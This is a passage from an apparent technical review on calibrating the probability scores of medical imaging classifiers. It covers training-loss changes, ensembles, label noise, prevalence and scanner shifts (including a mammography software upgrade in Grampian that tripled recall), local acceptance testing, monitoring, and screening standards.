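Moving the threshold worked as well as recalibration, so a clinic that needs only a yes or no would have gained almost nothing from recalibrating. When Rajaraman and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score (a threshold of 0.21 for the uncorrected retinal scores), the retinal network was 81.3% accurate with or without recalibration. The X-ray network was 63.5% accurate with the original scores and 64.0% accurate with the corrected ones, a difference of one image.

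Much of the error probably came from the difference in prevalence between training and testing. The retinal network trained on one diseased eye for every five healthy ones, but half of the test eyes were diseased, so by the prior-odds formula its odds should rise fivefold. A developer could make that correction without a calibration set. The fitted corrections suit only a population in which half the people have the disease. In a tuberculosis clinic with a prevalence of 5%, a corrected score of 0.50 would mean a risk of about 5%.

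Rajaraman and colleagues left out isotonic regression because it overfitted in pilot tests on their limited data. This fits the 2025 comparison by Hekler and colleagues, in which temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on medical images.

### Changing the training loss

Some developers try to prevent miscalibration by changing the loss that the network minimises in training. Focal loss multiplies the ordinary log-loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. If $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

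$$-(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q.$$

With focal loss at the common setting $\gamma=2$, an image that the network classifies correctly with a confidence of 0.9 contributes only 1% of its ordinary cross-entropy loss. Making the logits more extreme then lowers the loss very little, which reduces the overconfidence that long training can cause.

Focal loss can also make a network underconfident. If 90% of a group of patients have the disease, log-loss is lowest when the network predicts a disease probability of 0.90, but focal loss with $\gamma=2$ is lowest at about 0.69. Whether focal loss improves calibration depends on how much this pull towards 0.5 offsets the overconfidence from training. In Lilli and colleagues' study of urine cells, focal loss lowered the ECE of a standard network, but their own network, also trained with focal loss, was probably underconfident.

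Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the loss. With $K$ classes and a smoothing of $\varepsilon$, the target for the correct class is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$, and the target for each of the others is $\varepsilon/K$. In a two-class network with $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 0.95 and 0.05. For patients with a true risk of $r$, a perfectly trained network would output

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

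This is most harmful at the low end of the scale. A woman with a 0.0003 risk of breast cancer would get a score of 0.0503. Nobody would score below 0.05, so a programme that recalled everyone above 0.02 would recall every woman. Subtracting 0.05 from the score and dividing the result by 0.9 would recover the true risk if training had worked perfectly, but real scores at this end are rarely accurate enough for that.

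Other losses directly penalise poor calibration or confident mistakes. Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, compared six of these methods on heart MRI scans. The larger of their two tasks was diagnosing coronary artery disease, using scans from the UK Biobank research collection of 16,022 people, 1,638 of whom had the disease. They tested each network on 3,205 people and repeated each experiment three times. The table compares ordinary training with three of the six methods.

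| Training method | ECE | Overconfidence error | Largest gap in any bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Confidence Weight | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Soft ECE loss | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Paired Confidence Loss | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The overconfidence error counts only bins in which confidence is higher than accuracy. Confidence Weight increases the loss for patients whom the network misdiagnoses with high confidence. Soft ECE loss adds a smooth version of the ECE to the training loss, and Paired Confidence Loss penalises wrong diagnoses that have higher confidence than correct ones.

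Confidence Weight had the lowest ECE and the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), 71.9% compared with 70.0% for ordinary training. But it made the other three measures worse, including overconfidence error, which it should have reduced. Dawood and colleagues argue that overconfidence error may be the better measure in high-risk uses, and by that standard they prefer the other two methods in the table.

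The published description of Confidence Weight also contains an error, either in the formula or in the values given for its setting $w$, which are 1 and 2. At 1, the formula gives every patient the same weight, and at 2 it gives confident mistakes less weight than other cases. A developer should check the published code before using the method.

All of these networks remained badly calibrated. At its reported sensitivity and specificity, the network with ordinary training would get about 66% of diagnoses right. If it had been completely certain of every diagnosis, its ECE would have been 0.34. An ECE of 0.52 is possible only if confidence was too high in some bins and too low in others, which a single temperature couldn't fix.

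The other task was to predict which of 73 patients would benefit from a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The ECE was 0.22 with ordinary training and between 0.18 and 0.21 with the six methods. With so few patients, chance alone could explain these differences. Dawood and colleagues didn't compare any of the methods with temperature scaling, so their study gives no reason to retrain a network before trying that simpler correction.

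### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks, usually started from different random points. Suppose three networks give a diseased patient disease probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. The ensemble's score is 0.78, which is lower than the networks' average top-label confidence of 0.85 (the mean of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, since the third network predicts "healthy").

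An ensemble's top-label confidence is never higher than the average of its members' confidences, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the diagnosis. The ensemble is also usually a little more accurate than its members. Both changes improve calibration if the members are overconfident. In the retinopathy benchmark by Band and colleagues, an ensemble of three networks had an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a single network.

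If the members of an ensemble are already calibrated, averaging their scores makes the ensemble underconfident when it lowers confidence and raises accuracy. For example, three networks may each have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%. If their ensemble has an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 92%, it is underconfident by four percentage points. The developer can fix this by fitting a temperature, in this case below 1, to the averaged scores.

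The log-loss gives a firmer guarantee. For every patient, the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses, because the logarithm is concave. For the diseased patient above, the three losses average 0.33 and the ensemble's loss is 0.25. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, so adding a poor network to a good one can increase the loss.

Albzour and Lam tested this on their images of cervical cells. They ranked nine networks by eight measures of accuracy and reliability, then averaged the temperature-scaled scores of the top two, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M.

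| Measure | Swin-Tiny alone | Two networks | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| ECE | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.0032 |
| Log-loss | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| AURC | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |

Adding the second network hardly changed the ECE but reduced the AURC by 43%, which suggests that errors moved towards the low-confidence end of the ranking. That would help a clinic that refers uncertain cases. However, none of the differences between the pair and Swin-Tiny was statistically significant after correction for testing eight measures. The ECEs are probably underestimates, as in the rest of the study.

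Albzour and Lam also describe their related study on another type of cervical sample. Temperature scaling markedly improved every network and ensemble in that study, but once all were calibrated, the ensembles had no consistent advantage over the best single network. An ensemble of four takes four times as much computation to train and run, so a hospital should first check how much it would improve on a single recalibrated network.

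### Averaging altered copies of an image

Test-time augmentation, which Ayhan and colleagues used to measure uncertainty in retinal photographs, can also change the scores. If a network gives different scores to flipped, rotated or slightly brighter copies of an image, the average is usually less extreme than the original score.

The alterations must not hide the disease. A faint red dot may be the only sign of mild retinopathy, and blurring the photograph could remove it from most of the copies. The average score would then be too low for patients with early disease. Strong alterations can also push many scores towards the middle, which makes the network underconfident.

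How the software combines the runs also matters. In a related experiment, Dawood and colleagues gave their classifier 20 slightly different computer-drawn outlines of each heart and used the share of "diseased" results as the confidence. For coronary disease with ordinary training, the overconfidence error was 0.30, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary score. One likely reason is that a vote count doesn't reflect how close each vote was. If all 20 runs give a disease probability of 0.60, the average is 0.60, but the vote is unanimous, so the confidence is 1.

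### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration uses only the score, so it adds no information about the patient. Two patients with the same score before correction have the same score after it, even if one has a visible tumour that the network missed. Rajaraman and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the ranking of patients. For the retinal network trained on the fewest diseased eyes, the area was 0.903 both before and after correction.

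A network that gives many of its errors high confidence will still do so after recalibration. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which patients are referred in a two-class network, but can change it slightly when there are more classes. Platt scaling can change who is referred even with two classes, because its parameter $\alpha$ moves the point at which the corrected score is 0.5. This helps if class weighting had put that point in the wrong place, but it doesn't separate patients to whom the network gave the same score.

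Averaging the predictions of several networks or retraining a network can improve the ranking of cases by confidence, because both change the predictions. If errors and correct diagnoses have similar confidence, the developer needs a better network, an ensemble or more training images, and should recalibrate afterwards.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Wrong labels in the calibration set make a network look overconfident, so the fitted temperature is too high. Penso measured this effect by replacing 20% of the calibration labels with random wrong ones, then testing the recalibrated networks on correct labels. The table gives the ECE for ResNet-50, averaged over three training runs.

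| Images | Uncorrected | Temperature from correct labels | Temperature from 20% wrong labels | Penso's method, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Skin lesions | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.025 |

With wrong labels in the calibration set, temperature scaling was worse than no correction on all three collections. The fitted temperature rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The wrong labels all biased the fit in the same direction, so they didn't average out even over the 11,212 images in the chest X-ray calibration set, and a larger set would not have solved the problem.

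Penso corrects the accuracy in each bin before choosing the temperature. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $k-1$ classes. If the network agrees with a share $\tilde{A}$ of the labels in a bin, its true accuracy there is about

$$A=\frac{\tilde{A}-\varepsilon/(k-1)}{1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon/(k-1)}.$$

If a two-class network agrees with 89.2% of the labels in a bin, and 10% of those labels are wrong, the formula gives a true accuracy of (0.892 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 99%. The method requires only the overall label error rate, so it works without identifying the wrong labels.

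In the experiments above, Penso's method used the true rate of labelling errors. When the software had to estimate that rate, the method's performance varied by dataset. On the chest X-rays, more than 60% of which showed no disease, the method had an ECE of 0.129 when 5% of the labels were wrong, compared with 0.057 for ordinary temperature scaling. Penso attributes the failure to this imbalance, because labelling errors cannot be estimated reliably when one class dominates. Medical datasets are often imbalanced in this way.

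The formula also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how difficult an image is. But readers make more mistakes on ambiguous images, where the network's confidence is also likely to be low. Most labels in the high-confidence bins would then be right, so the formula would adjust the accuracy there too far upwards and leave some overconfidence uncorrected.

Labels from a majority vote can cause the opposite problem. In an artificial example by Tao and colleagues, the vote hid real disagreement and the fitted temperature was too low. Developers should therefore find out how each label was produced before fitting anything. A few hundred labels that experts have checked against biopsies or follow-up are more useful than thousands of doubtful ones.

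### Choosing a correction by the size of the calibration set

The developer should start with distortions whose cause is known. The prior-odds formula can undo the effect of class weights or adjust for a different prevalence without a calibration set. Which fitted correction to use then depends mainly on how many patients are in the rarer class, usually the diseased ones, so a calibration set of 10,000 people with 60 cancers is small.

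The precision of the fitted shift $\alpha$ is a rough guide to the size of the set. At a prevalence of 27% and with scores as informative as network A's, a set with 100 diseased patients determines the shift to within a factor of about 1.4 in the odds, and a set with 1,000 determines it to within a factor of about 1.1. The boundaries below are approximate.

A one-parameter correction suits a small dataset, with fewer than about 100 diseased patients. Temperature scaling is appropriate if the scores are too extreme in both directions. If they are too high or too low throughout, it is better to fit only $\alpha$ and keep $\beta$ at 1. A dataset this small has too few patients to compare several methods reliably.

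For a medium-sized calibration set, with about 100 to 1,000 diseased patients, Platt scaling on the logits suits a two-class network and temperature scaling suits one with more classes. Beta calibration is worth trying if the reliability diagram shows that the error differs between the two ends of the scale. The methods can be compared by their cross-validated log-loss, with all of a patient's images kept in the same fold.

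Spline calibration and isotonic regression are worth adding to the comparison if the dataset has more than about 1,000 diseased patients and several hundred patients with scores near each threshold that the clinic uses. The simpler method is still preferable unless a flexible one has a clearly lower log-loss on patients left out of the fit. Isotonic regression can set low scores to exactly zero, which is worth checking for if the clinic relies on very low scores.

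## Checking the scores at a new hospital

A correction matches a network's scores to one group of patients, one set of machines and one way of making the diagnosis. If any of these differs at the next hospital, the corrected scores can be wrong there even though the network is the same. Researchers call such a difference dataset shift. Whether a hospital can repair the scores depends on what differs.

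### Prevalence, equipment, patients and labels

The scores are easiest to correct when only the prevalence has changed, because the prior-odds formula needs no new diagnoses from the hospital. Patient selection and the season are among the common causes of changes in prevalence, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition for software that detects early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus.

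A different camera or scanner changes the image of the same patient. If this pushes all the scores up or down, the hospital can recalibrate them using data from local patients, but recalibration can't help if the new images hide the signs of disease. For example, when Hekler and colleagues damaged dermoscopy images, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

A hospital may also see earlier stages of the disease than the developer did, or more people with conditions that resemble it. The prior-odds formula then no longer applies, and local recalibration can make the scores right only on average.

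Finally, two hospitals may define the disease differently. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The software's sensitivity was 54% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months (2,001 cancers), and 91% when they counted only the cancers found at the screening itself (876). A score calibrated to the wider definition would therefore predict more than twice as many cancers as a hospital using the narrower one would record. Recalibrating to local diagnoses removes the mismatch, but the hospital should first decide which definition to use.

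### A score of 0.80 in a screening programme

Suppose a network is well calibrated in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients there, it gives 50 a disease probability of 0.80, and 40 of those 50 have the disease. It therefore gives a score of 0.80 to 40 of the 200 patients with the disease (20%) and 10 of the 800 without it (1.25%).

A screening programme then uses the network on 10,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease. If only the prevalence has changed, 40 of the 200 diseased people get a score of 0.80, and so do about 122 of the 9,800 healthy ones. Only about 25% of the people with this score are diseased. The prior-odds formula gives the same answer:

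$$\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80}=0.33,\qquad \frac{0.33}{1.33}=0.25.$$

The shift also moves every threshold. To recall people whose true risk is above 5%, the programme would have to recall those with uncorrected scores above 0.39. If it applied the 5% threshold to the uncorrected scores, it would recall everyone with a true risk above 0.4%.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau and colleagues measured this effect on 30 medical image classification tasks. Calibration error grew as prevalence moved further from its value in the development data. Temperature scaling wasn't enough to correct the error because it can't change the sign of a logit. In the example above, the logit would have to go from 1.39 to −1.12.

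Affine scaling did repair the scores. It multiplies all the logits by one fitted number and adds a separate fitted number for each class. With two classes, this amounts to Platt scaling on the logits. The developer fits it on the old calibration set, but weights each patient so that the classes have the proportions expected at the new site. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and each healthy patient gets 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. The fit then corrects for both the new prevalence and any existing overconfidence, without labelled images from the new hospital.

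Godau and colleagues build this into a five-step workflow: estimate the local prevalence, recalibrate for it, choose a performance measure that accounts for it, set the decision threshold, and only then test the network on data from the new site. A longer version appeared in a journal as *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025).

The workflow should include the performance measure because some familiar measures change with prevalence even when the network works the same way. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, 69% of positive results are correct at a prevalence of 20%, but only 16% are at a prevalence of 2%. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) point out in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* that an AUC from a study of selected cases and controls doesn't determine either the share of positive results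 that are correct or the workload of a screening programme.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of local prevalence. If the programme assumes a prevalence of 2%, it will convert a score of 0.80 to a risk of 25%, but the actual risk is 14% if the true prevalence is 1% and 33% if it is 3%. A hospital can take the prevalence from its own records or a disease registry, or estimate it from the scores alone with the procedure of Saerens and colleagues. The software starts with an initial estimate, adjusts every score to that prevalence, uses the average of the adjusted scores as the next estimate, and repeats this until the estimate stops changing. This works if the scores were calibrated to begin with and only the prevalence has changed. If a new camera raises all the scores, the procedure will wrongly attribute the rise to more disease and adjust the scores to a prevalence that is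 too high.

### Calibration measured on new patients

Tests on outside patients report the AUC more often than any measure of calibration. The review by Aziz and colleagues gives several examples. In one, a network that detects chronic kidney disease from electrocardiograms had an AUC of 0.885 at the original centre, which fell to 0.861 at a community hospital. But the AUC would not have changed in the screening example, even though a score of 0.80 was wrong by 55 percentage points.

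Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, measured calibration on new patients for networks that recognise leukaemic cells in microscope images. The networks were trained on 10,661 images of cells from 73 people and tested on 1,867 images from 28 others. Albzour fitted the temperatures on the development patients and applied them unchanged to the new ones.

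| Model | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| ViT-Tiny, a small transformer | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| LightGBM, decision trees on a network's features | 0.158 | 0.093 |

The transformer's fitted temperature was 1.00, so its scores needed no temperature adjustment on the development patients, yet its ECE on the new patients was 0.091. No one could have predicted this error from the temperature fitted on the development patients.

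These numbers are less precise than they look because the 1,867 images came from only 28 people, with about 67 cells each. If errors on cells from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the images carry as much information as about 250 independent ones. A perfectly calibrated network with evenly spread scores would then have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. The gap between the two EfficientNets could easily be noise. When Albzour resampled whole patients, the interval for EfficientNet-B0's AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.93.

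Albzour calls this an external test, but both groups come from the same public collection, and the share of leukaemic cells was almost the same (68% and 65%). The test shows what happens with new patients, but not necessarily at a new hospital. Even so, something besides the change of patients may have differed, because LightGBM had an AUC of 0.88 in cross-validation on people left out of training, but 0.74 on the 28 new people. The images may have differed in staining or in some other way, or the 28 may just have been harder to classify.

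A brain MRI study from the same year reports much better results. Younis, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *A calibration-aware hierarchical CNN-SWIN fusion framework for robust Cross-Dataset brain MRI analysis*, trained networks to classify scans as showing one of three kinds of brain tumour or no tumour. They trained the networks on one public collection, BRISC, and tested them on another, BT-MRI. Their own network, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer, classified 99.2% of the test images correctly with an ECE of 0.004. A plain ResNet50 had an ECE of 0.006, and a transformer alone had 0.029. None of the networks was recalibrated.

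The two collections are probably not independent. Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2025) made BRISC by cleaning a public set of 7,023 images in four categories, and BT-MRI has the same number of images in the same categories. Both collections have 1,457 training and 300 test images of pituitary tumours, and 306 test images of meningiomas. BRISC therefore looks like a cleaned subset of BT-MRI or of a copy of it. If the cleaning kept the original split between training and test images, the networks were not trained on the test images, but they were trained on images from the same source. Some training and test images may also show the same patients, because the original set had no patient identifiers and Fateh and colleagues could not guarantee that no patient appeared in both.

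The study is weak evidence about a change of hospital, because an accuracy of 99% is typical of an ordinary test on held-out images. The comparison between the two best networks is also fragile, since the difference between an ECE of 0.004 and one of 0.006 is equivalent to fewer than three of the 1,311 test images. The Indian retinal photographs in the benchmark by Band and colleagues are better evidence, because they came from other cameras and another population. The ECE rose for most methods on those photographs.

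### A software upgrade that tripled the recall rate

A small change between hospitals can upset a classifier's scores, as an example from breast screening shows. Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 past examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia had been trained on mammograms from several makes of machine, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine used in Grampian. At the developer's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was with the scores and the threshold.

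The developer then used a sample of local examinations to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's recall rate over time, it jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines, matching the dates when the machines' software was upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had altered Mia, but its monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% on images from the old version and between 24% and 39% on images from the new one. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed between about 3% and 8%, so a change in the women being screened is unlikely to explain the jump.

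Grampian needed a threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after. A woman with a score of 0.35 would be recalled under the old software but not the new. With the two thresholds, Mia's recall rate on the examinations not used for tuning fell to 13.0%. Mia flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. The first reader flagged 86.1% of them and recalled 5.4% of the women.

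Testing beforehand on machines from many manufacturers helps, but it doesn't cover every model and version. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated using the same product as one of two readers on 275,900 cases from seven European sites, with machines from four manufacturers. The recall rate was no worse than with two human readers, within a set margin. This result and the one from Grampian can both be right, because machines from the same manufacturer can process images differently.

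Such variation is routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. It did not measure the effect on diagnostic software. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies by software version. Software versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the machine used in Grampian account for 4.3% of the studies, while a single version of an older machine accounts for 45.8%. A network trained on such a collection would learn from few images like those many clinics now produce.

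Google's software had a similar weakness. Kelly and colleagues found that it recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one.

### Subgroups within one hospital

A classifier's scores can be well calibrated across all of a hospital's patients but too high or too low for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 patients with a suspicious mole get a melanoma probability of 0.70, and 700 of them have melanoma. That includes 648 of the 900 patients with lighter skin (72%) and 52 of the 100 with darker skin (52%). The overall reliability diagram shows perfect calibration at 0.70, but the scores for patients with darker skin are 18 percentage points too high.

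This can happen because the training set had few images of the smaller group. It can also happen when a network detects disease equally well in both groups but has no information about which group a patient belongs to. If a disease is rarer among younger women and the network uses only the image, the same score corresponds to a lower risk for a younger woman. A score of 0.10 that is correct at a prevalence of 1% should be 0.07 in an age group with a prevalence of 0.7%. The prior-odds formula can correct this if the software also receives the patient's age.

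Kelly and colleagues compared calibration curves across subgroups of the screened women and found no worrying differences at the thresholds they used. The software somewhat overestimated the probability of cancer for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, but mostly at thresholds outside the range used in the study. Lower prevalence could explain the overestimation in the younger women, though the study did not test this. Kelly and colleagues also note that the score was not a well-calibrated probability of cancer for women in general, so the curves show that the error was similar across groups, but not that it was small.

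A difference in false positives between groups is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure calibration. Derek Nguyen of Duke University and his co-workers found that race and age influenced the false positives of a mammography program approved in the United States, according to Healthcare in Europe. A group can have more false positives because its scores are too high, or because more of its healthy members have images that resemble cancer. Mammography results also can't show how skin tone affects a classifier's scores on photographs of skin.

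Most hospitals have too few patients to check the software's performance in each subgroup on their own. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the software's sensitivity with a human reader's to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their sample of nearly 116,000 women included only 21 with cancer whose recorded ethnicity was mixed. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results, provided they record ethnicity, age and sex in the same way.

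### A local acceptance test

Before a hospital collects any data, it needs the developer to disclose the prevalence and definition of disease in the calibration set, the machines and software versions that produced the images, and any class weighting. It must also be able to see the raw score and change the threshold. If the product shows only "recall" or "no recall" and the developer controls the cut-off, the hospital can't fix the problems it detects.

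The hospital can start the test with past patients whose diagnoses are known. Collins and colleagues recommend including 100 to 200 patients with the disease, which requires a sample of 500 to 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20% and 5,000 to 10,000 at 2%. If confirming diagnoses is expensive, the hospital can take a sample of 10,000 at 2% prevalence, include all 200 patients with the disease and a random fifth of the 9,800 without it, and count each healthy patient five times in the analysis.

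Thresholds must be set on recent images. Kelly and colleagues set theirs on mammograms from about 2016, then ran the software live at two London services in the winter of 2023 to 2024, without letting it influence any decision. They aimed for a recall rate at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the software recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of the women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the readers. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images. New thresholds lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the readers at both services, so the second service was still far outside the target.

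A silent run like this should therefore follow the test on past patients. It checks the current machines and the whole path from the scanner to the score without affecting patients' care, but collecting enough diagnoses takes time. In South Birmingham, Mia ran silently beside the usual two readers for eight months. In that time the readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer, according to an abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024).

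Three plots cover most of what can go wrong:

- A histogram of the scores for each machine and software version, beside the developer's own. This needs no diagnoses and would have exposed the problem in Grampian within weeks.
- A reliability diagram with intervals and the number of patients in each bin, plus an enlarged version around the clinic's threshold. Subgroups with enough diseased patients get their own diagrams.
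- The share of diseased patients among those the software would clear or leave without a second reader, as the cut-off varies.

The calibration intercept and slope can show whether prevalence alone has changed. If prevalence falls from 20% to 2% and nothing else changes, the slope should stay at 1 and the intercept should be about −2.5, the natural logarithm of 0.0204/0.25. With 100 diseased patients, chance can move the intercept by about 0.3 either way. An intercept of −2.4 would therefore fit a pure change in prevalence, and the formula would be enough. An intercept of −1.2 would mean that something else is raising the disease rate at each score, such as a different patient group or a different definition of disease, and the hospital should look for the cause before correcting the scores.

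Recalibration is appropriate when the software ranks local patients well enough for the job and the error follows a simple pattern. A shift in the intercept alone can be corrected by fitting one number, while a slope clearly different from 1 requires Platt scaling. The hospital then has to check the corrected scores on patients it left out of the fit. If the error depends on the machine, as in Grampian, each machine or version needs its own correction, and the software needs a way to select the right one.

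The hospital should refuse the system if no threshold gives acceptable sensitivity and specificity, because recalibration doesn't improve the ranking. It should write down the minimum for each before it sees any results, and compare that minimum with the lower end of the interval, not with the estimate. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 100 diseased patients could really be 84%, and on 200 it could be 86%. The hospital should also refuse the system if it confidently clears too many diseased patients, or if a subgroup's scores are badly wrong and can't be corrected separately. Grampian is a borderline case because, after the correction, Mia found more of the cancers than the first reader but recalled more than twice as many women. That might be acceptable if two radiologists examine every disagreement, but not if Mia's recall sent women straight to a biopsy clinic.

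### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

A system that passes the test can still go wrong when someone upgrades a scanner or the developer replaces the network. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial mammography programs get regular updates. A hospital can easily detect a change in the network by running a fixed archive of a few hundred local images through each new version and comparing the scores. The archive can't reveal a change in the scanner because its images stay the same, so the hospital also has to monitor the scores of new patients.

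In cancer screening, the true diagnoses may take years to arrive, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a substitute during the live run. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and the software normally recalls 5% of them, or 25. By chance alone, the weekly number will vary between about 10 and 40. A tripling to 75 would be noticeable within a week, but a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 4,300 women, or nearly nine weeks, to exceed the variation expected by chance. The limits used in practice have to be wider because the mix of women also varies. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both the software's and the readers' results. Plotting the readers' recall rate alongside the software's helps to distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the software.

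The recall rate barely changes when the software starts missing cancers. If 8 of every 1,000 women have cancer and the software stops detecting half of the cancers it used to find, the recall rate falls by less than half a percentage point. The average score and the histogram have the same weakness. They can show that the images have changed, but not whether the software still recognises disease in them.

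*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* cites a 2026 method by Roschewitz and colleagues that automatically detects shifts, including shifts in prevalence. Identifying the kind of shift matters as much as detecting it, because the prior-odds formula corrects the scores when prevalence has changed but makes them worse when the scanner has changed.

Once diagnoses arrive, a fair comparison needs the same length of follow-up for both sets of results. Kelly and colleagues had only three months of outcomes from the live run, so they recalculated the older results with a three-month limit before comparing the two. Otherwise the software would have seemed to improve greatly, only because the cancers it missed in the live run had not yet been diagnosed.

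Checking the scores is harder when only referred patients get a definite diagnosis. Suppose the software refers 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and tests show that 100 of those referred have the disease. Nobody tests the other 9,000. If the hospital counts them all as healthy, the software's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

The hospital can solve this by testing a random sample of the cleared patients. If it tests 900 of the 9,000 and finds two with the disease, each represents ten cases, so the software missed about 20. The estimated sensitivity is then 100/120, or 83%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true figure could be anywhere between about 58% and 98%. The hospital can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling cleared patients near the threshold more heavily, as long as it records each patient's chance of selection and weights each result by the inverse of that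 chance.

Selective testing can also distort the reliability diagram. For example, a network might assign a disease probability of 0.30 to 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, so the score is right. A doctor picks 50 of them for a biopsy, partly because of symptoms that aren't in the network's input, and 25 of those 50 have the disease. The recorded disease rate at this score is 50%, so the network appears underconfident. A hospital that refitted its correction on these biopsies would raise scores that were already right.

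Human readers who work independently provide a partial check, because they refer some patients whom the software would clear. This check weakens once the software replaces one reader, and it disappears for patients whom no human sees. A programme that intends to clear patients automatically therefore has to plan for random checks from the start.

When monitoring raises an alarm, the hospital should go back to having people read the images from the affected machine, and look for the cause before changing any threshold. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can make up for moderate drift, but a substantial change in how machines acquire the images may require the developer to retrain the network.

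## What regulators, screening programmes and reporting guidelines ask for

Official requirements for diagnostic software mostly concern sensitivity and specificity. The American rule for retinal software doesn't mention calibration, and neither do the articles on transparency, oversight and accuracy in the European Union's AI Act. British screening advisers compare automated grading with grading by humans, who don't give probabilities. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for research papers, does include calibration, but it isn't binding on manufacturers.

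### The 85% and 80% minimums apply to human graders

In 2017, Leibig and colleagues compared their networks with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, which they described as the NHS minimum for detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Later retinopathy studies used the same thresholds. The English screening programme set them for the staff who grade photographs, not for software.

Graders take a monthly online test of 20 image sets. Public Health England's *The management of grading quality* (2015) describes how local programmes should act on the results, which cover each grader's last ten tests.

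| Result | Flag | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 85% | Green | The grader continues as normal |
| Sensitivity above 80% but not above 85% | Amber | The grader continues with closer monitoring and perhaps more training |
| Specificity of 80% or less | Amber | The same |
| Sensitivity of 80% or less | Red | The grader stops unsupervised work until a review is complete |

The agency looked at 140,000 tests by 1,200 graders and chose limits that would pick out unusually poor results. It didn't base them on the harm of a missed case or a false alarm. Public Health England's *How we’re getting it right for testing and training* (2017) repeats the limits of 85% and 80% for a green flag. The government's web page on taking part in the test, Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* (last updated in October 2024), still refers to minimum standards of sensitivity and specificity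 but gives no numbers.

A network's score of 85% on a research collection is not equivalent to passing the graders' test. An image set normally enters the test only if three highly ranked graders agree on it, so the test probably contains fewer ambiguous cases than ordinary screening does. The test is also small, so a grader with a true sensitivity of 85% could easily score between 75% and 95% in a year when 50 of their 200 image sets show sight-threatening disease. The guidance treats a green flag as a sign that a grader knows how to grade, not as a measure of their daily work.

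### How British screening evaluates automated grading

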